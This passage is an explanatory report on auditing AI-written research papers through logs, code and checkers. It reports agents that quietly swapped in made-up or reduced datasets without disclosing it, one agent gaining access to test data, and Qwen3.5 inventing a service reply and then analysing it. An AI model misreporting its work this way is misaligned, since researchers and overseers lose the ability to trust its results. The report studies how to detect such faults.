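For each fault, the researchers assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without, and labelled them by hand. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant a leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, then edited the logs to match.

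The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from May 2025. It received the paper, a description of the task and rules for spotting the fault in question, and answered yes or no. In the second condition it also received the logs and code.

| Fault | Paper only: detection rate | Paper only: false-positive rate | With logs and code: detection rate | With logs and code: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
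| Easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The table comes from the December 2025 version of the study, in which overall accuracy rose from 51% to 74%. The journal PNAS published a newer version in 2026, in which accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.5%, according to Liu and colleagues. The newer figures are the better guide to the overall effect.

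With the paper alone, the reviewer flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones. With the artifacts, a flag multiplied the odds of a fault by about 2.6 (78.3 ÷ 30.0). This is an improvement, but many flags would still be false alarms where faults are uncommon. If 100 of 1,000 papers had one of these faults, the reviewer in the table would flag 78 faulty papers and 270 sound ones, so only 22% of its flags would be correct.

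Post-hoc selection is the clearest example of why logs help. Reviewers caught it twice as often, while false alarms barely changed, because the fault is leaving runs out of the paper, and the log lists those runs.

The gain for data leakage is larger but harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues describe planting leaks in the code and logs but don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, a reviewer given only the paper had no way to detect the leaks.

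The reviewer was also told which fault to look for, unlike a referee writing a general report. But Gemini 2.5 Flash is old and small by late-2026 standards, and a current model would probably make better use of the files. The logs and code were always provided together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

### Datasets that changed without notice

The same study includes an example of a fault that only the artifacts can expose. In the test with deliberately mislabelled data, The AI Scientist v2's implausibly high scores in four of 20 runs came from datasets that it had cut down or made up. It also changed the dataset in one other run, and Agent Laboratory changed it in two of 20. Neither of Agent Laboratory's papers disclosed the change.

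The scores from these last three runs looked ordinary. In one of them, Agent Laboratory reported 66%, where the wrong labels limited an honest method to about 70%. But the system had generated a synthetic dataset, according to its logs to make training or prototyping faster.

A reviewer with the logs could find this by comparing the dataset the paper names with the one the program loaded. The 66% came from a real run, but on different data, so it is misattributed.

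### The right number in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that unsupported numbers were usually misattributed. They hand-labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions to the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. After they excluded experimental settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained, and 53 of these had no proper source.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and the other six had no source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included many easily traced numbers in the sample. After correcting for this, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. Two annotators separately labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed on 45, so the categories seem clear enough to apply.

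Some of the mistakes were subtle. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the matching value in the files was a standard deviation from a different experiment. Another presented the result of a single run as the average of three, much like case B. A third reported an overhead factor of 1.57, but the matching value in the files was the number of seconds a step had taken.

The obvious automated check, searching the files for each number in the paper, is nearly useless for finding unsupported numbers. It accepted between 87% and 95% of them, because an agent's files contain so many values that almost any number matches one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also took numbers from the papers and made them wrong by increasing the last decimal place by seven, and 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files.

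Descriptions of methods fail checks even more often than numbers do. In the benchmark's official judgments, papers failed 52% of the checks on whether the code matched the paper, compared with 38% of the checks on where numbers came from. In a separate audit of 60 machine-written papers, the method described matched the code in seven of 15 papers from a system designed to link every claim to its evidence, and in at most two of 15 from any other system. None of that system's 830 references were invented, compared with 4% to 25% of the other systems' references.

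### A checker that compares labels

The rule-based checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built looks at the words around a number as well as its value.

The checker first extracts each decimal, percentage and number in scientific notation from the paper. It records the surrounding words, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table. It then looks for the same value, allowing for rounding, in the experiments' result files and logs. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because a number can appear there without coming from an experiment.

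The checker then scores how well the words around the number in the paper fit the label of each match:

score = words in common ÷ √(distinct words in both together × words in the paper's claim)

Finally, the checker repeats the search with ten slightly different values, called decoys. If a decoy's match fits the claim at least as well as the original match, the original could easily be a coincidence. The checker certifies a number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of all ten decoys.

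Case C, in which the 84.3% is a validation accuracy reported as test accuracy, shows what each step can do. Suppose the significant words in the claim are "classifier", "test", "accuracy", "mean", "five" and "runs", and the label in the file is "classifier validation accuracy mean". The two have three words in common and seven distinct words between them, so the score is

3 ÷ √(7 × 6) ≈ 0.46

This is well above 0.12, so the score alone would let the mistake through. The decoys might still catch it. For 84.3%, they run from 83.3% to 85.3% in steps of 0.2 percentage points, leaving out 84.3% itself. If the true test accuracy is 83.7% and the file records it as "classifier test accuracy mean", the 83.7% decoy scores 0.67 and the checker does not certify the claim. If the true figure is 81.9%, no decoy matches it, and the checker could certify the false claim.

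Mistakes like this were uncommon. The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and the annotators had found a proper source for 78 of those 85 (92%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues had fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have tuned the checker to produce this result.

The drawback is that the checker certifies few results. Judging by the held-out sample, in a typical paper with 100 reported results it would certify about 23, one of them wrongly. About 44 of the other 77 would also have a proper source, so anyone who treated all 77 as false would be wrong more often than right.

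The checker fails to certify some sound numbers for mundane reasons. When a sentence reports several results, many of its words don't belong to any particular one, which lowers the score. In a large grid of similar results, a decoy often matches as well as the real value. A log line with a vague label may fit better than the true source. None of these is a sign of dishonesty, so a reviewer can use an uncertified number only to decide where to look next.

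### Language models with access to the evidence

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 do the same task. For each number, they gave it the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the three best matches the checker had found in the files.

On the 129 results not used to tune any of the methods, the model accepted 91 of the 94 with a proper source, while the checker certified 51. But the model also accepted more unsupported results. Across all the labelled results, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were misattributed numbers. The model rejected all six results that had no source, so it seems better at detecting missing sources than misattributed numbers, although six is a very small sample.

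The checker and the model work well together. Both accepted 52 of the 129 results, and 51 of those had a proper source. When the model accepted a number that the checker did not certify, the model was right 80% of the time.

A model can also judge a whole submission with all its files open, as GPT-6 Astra did for *Into the Unknown*, but it doesn't necessarily check everything. On average, only 2.4 of the benchmark's questions per submission are about where numbers came from, while the 99 papers that the rule-based checker processed contain about 147 numbers each. An agent that reports its headline results correctly could pass even if many of its other numbers have no clear source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that this happened with papers by Claude Opus 5.5, but they haven't confirmed it.

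The verdict also depends on which model is the judge. Astra passed six of 30 submissions. When Opus 5.5 regraded them, it passed 12, including seven that Astra had failed, and it failed one that Astra had passed. Each judge was consistent when it repeated its own grading, so chance explains little of the difference. Nobody checked the disagreements by hand, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

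Opus 5.5 marked fewer checks as failed than Astra did for every company's agents. The difference was largest for agents from Anthropic, which makes Opus 5.5, at 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for OpenAI's and 3.8 for the open-weight models. With so few submissions, this apparent bias towards Anthropic's agents could be chance. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to the files, which may account for some of the gap between them.

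### A record designed for auditing

Most of these audits had only the files an agent happened to leave. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that organises its record from the start so that someone can question it. The system saves a checkpoint for every action, including each analysis, literature search and piece of internal reasoning, along with the code at that point.

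A separate audit agent can use these checkpoints to find the analysis behind a claim, rerun it, or carry out a follow-up from an earlier stage of the project. Scientists can also ask it questions before deciding what the system should investigate next.

Queen and colleagues tested the audit agent by inserting errors into the records of finished research. The agent achieved an F1 of 96.5%, so it must have found at least about 93% of the errors, and at least about 93% of its flags must have been correct. If either share were lower, F1 would be below 96.5% even if the other were perfect. If half the claims in the test were faulty, the false-positive rate was at most about 7%.

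This is far better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's results, but the tests differ in more than the quality of the records. Choosing an easy benchmark contradicts nothing in the record, so it may be harder to detect than an error inserted into an otherwise intact record, which may contradict many other entries. The system's own developers also designed the test.

The study also compared people with and without the audit agent. Participants who could use it reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the proportion of participants who had only the paper and code. The study also reports that people found 14 times as many valid errors with the agent as by manual review. These ratios are large partly because the group without the agent did poorly. Its proportion was at most about 11%, since nine times that proportion cannot exceed 100%. People are evidently not effective at finding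 such errors by reading a machine's paper and code unaided.

The audit agent also found a real leak of the kind that Luo and colleagues had to plant. During one project, the system had gained access to test data while developing a model. Queen and colleagues identified the round in which this happened, restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the access and reran the affected research. With only a finished paper, they could have withdrawn the result but would have had trouble repairing it.

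### When the log contains the false number

In most of the cases so far, the paper disagreed with the files. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) also tested cases where the two agree on something false. Dong, an independent researcher, registered the hypotheses and stopping rules before running the models, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

The test used 74 small scientific programs whose correct output was known. Each came with a log, a results file and a short report that gave the source of every number. Dong made a faulty copy of each set. In 49 of the copies, the fault made the report, results file and log disagree. In the other 25, Dong wrote the same false value, either 1,000 times too large or 5% off, into all three.

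A rule-based check that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 altered copies with inconsistent files and none of the 25 with consistent files. It also flagged none of the unaltered sets. These results were almost inevitable because the check only tests whether the files agree, so it can't detect alterations that keep them consistent.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read the same material four times and flagged 23 of the 25 consistent fabrications, usually by working out from the code what the result should be. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, but the value was 1,000 in the report, results file and log. Two of the 23 flags rested on wrong calculations, which leaves 21 with sound reasons.

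This success probably won't carry over to most machine-learning papers. The programs were small enough for a model to trace without running them, but nobody can calculate a classifier's accuracy by reading the code that trains it. If an agent wrote 0.843 into five log files without training anything, the rule-based check would accept the number. A model might catch the fabrication if the files included the script that wrote those logs. Otherwise, it could judge little more than whether the result was plausible.

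### How many false alarms?

GPT-5.6 Terra also flagged 12 of the 74 unaltered sets, a false-positive rate of 16%. Dong read all 12 flags and found that eight pointed to real defects Dong had accidentally introduced, such as a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation. The other four were mistaken, which would lower the false-positive rate to about 5%. Code, logs and data give a reviewer many more small defects like these to find.

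The instructions mattered even more when Dong had Terra review scientific code. Each program was one step of a larger research problem. When the task description covered the whole problem, Terra flagged 69% of the correct programs at least once in eight readings, sometimes because the program solved only its own step. When Dong rewrote the description to focus on that step, the share of correct programs flagged fell to 36%, but the detection rate also fell, from 88% to 73%.

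When a reviewer reads the same code eight times and any objection counts as a flag, it flags more defective programs but also more correct ones. With a single reading and the better instructions, Terra flagged 62% of defective programs and 20% of correct ones. Some of those correct programs may have deserved a flag, because the benchmark contains contradictory instructions.

In a third test, models looked for faults in tables of scientific data. Terra flagged four of 140 clean tables, while Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model, flagged 67. In at least 48 of those 67 cases, Haiku made a claim that was plainly wrong about the file it had been given, such as miscounting the rows or reporting that a column was missing when it was there.

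A set of fixed rules raised no false alarms on clean tables, which was better than either model. It also found 92 of 140 faulty tables, compared with 65 for Terra. Together, the rules and Terra found 112, because Terra caught some faults that the rules didn't cover. In one table, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differed by up to 135 picometres. Someone had converted that one value to a different unit.

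### What the files cannot settle

Missing files are hard to interpret. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no source for six numbers. Some appeared to be quoted from earlier papers, and others looked like calculations that the agent had made while writing and never saved. The team could not show that any of the six were fabricated. At Agents4Science, when a submission's results were missing, Claude Code could rate it as high-risk but could not establish what had happened.

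The files can also be false. An agent often writes its own logs, so a fabricated result and its supporting evidence can come from the same script, as when Qwen3.5 invented a reply from an online service and then analysed it. Luo and colleagues warn that some faults never appear in the logs. Records are more trustworthy if software outside the agent's control creates them, but that software can accurately record the output of a script that prints made-up numbers, so someone still needs to read the script.

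Some submissions have too many files to check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker finished 102 of the benchmark's 135 submissions. Another 15 ran past a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes, 16 exceeded the 10 gigabytes of storage, and two failed for other reasons. A conference that required every artifact would need a plan for submissions this large.

Even a complete and honest record can describe a bad experiment. Alfaqeeh and colleagues stress that certifying a number establishes only where it came from. In 20 of Dong's faulty tables, the column of outcomes had been shuffled, so that each row had another row's outcome. A model trained on such a table would learn nothing useful, yet every number in the resulting paper could match its log. Terra flagged none of the 20. It also missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which can leak test data into training if copies of the same row end up in both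 sets.

Bugs in code are also hard to find by reading. On ordinary programming tasks, Terra flagged 11% of defective programs in one reading. In eight readings it flagged 30% of them, but also 16% of correct programs. The cases were difficult because every defective program had already passed one set of tests. In many of the cases the models missed, the instructions also didn't make clear what the program should do, so a reviewer couldn't have known that the behaviour was wrong.

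Rerunning an experiment produces new evidence, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the log. In Dong's test of reported results, rerunning the programs missed only four faults, all changes to values so close to zero that they fell within the permitted margin of error. But those programs were small. On the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, the typical project took GPT-6 Astra 1.3 hours and DeepSeek V4 Pro 19.5 hours. Multiplying each agent's typical time by its 15 projects gives about 1,000 hours across all the agents. Some of that time went to planning and writing, which a reviewer wouldn't need to repeat, but the experiments could use up to eight high-end graphics processors at once.

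A rerun may also fail to settle whether a number is real. Suppose that the accuracy of the classifier in the 84.3% example varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Two honest averages of five runs could then differ by up to about

1.96 × √(0.5² ÷ 5 + 0.5² ÷ 5) ≈ 0.6

percentage points through chance alone. If a reviewer repeated the five runs and got 83.9%, the original figure could be real or it could be a good guess. The random seeds would help here, because they let a reviewer repeat the original runs almost exactly instead of making new ones.

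To save money, a reviewer could rerun only some of the experiments. If two of a paper's 20 results are fabricated and the reviewer picks five at random, the chance of picking at least one of the fabricated ones is

1 − (15 × 14) ÷ (20 × 19) ≈ 45%

With ten reruns, the reviewer's chance of catching a fabricated result rises to 76%. The reviewer could improve that chance by first rerunning the results with the weakest support in the logs, but this wouldn't work if an agent had fabricated the logs too.
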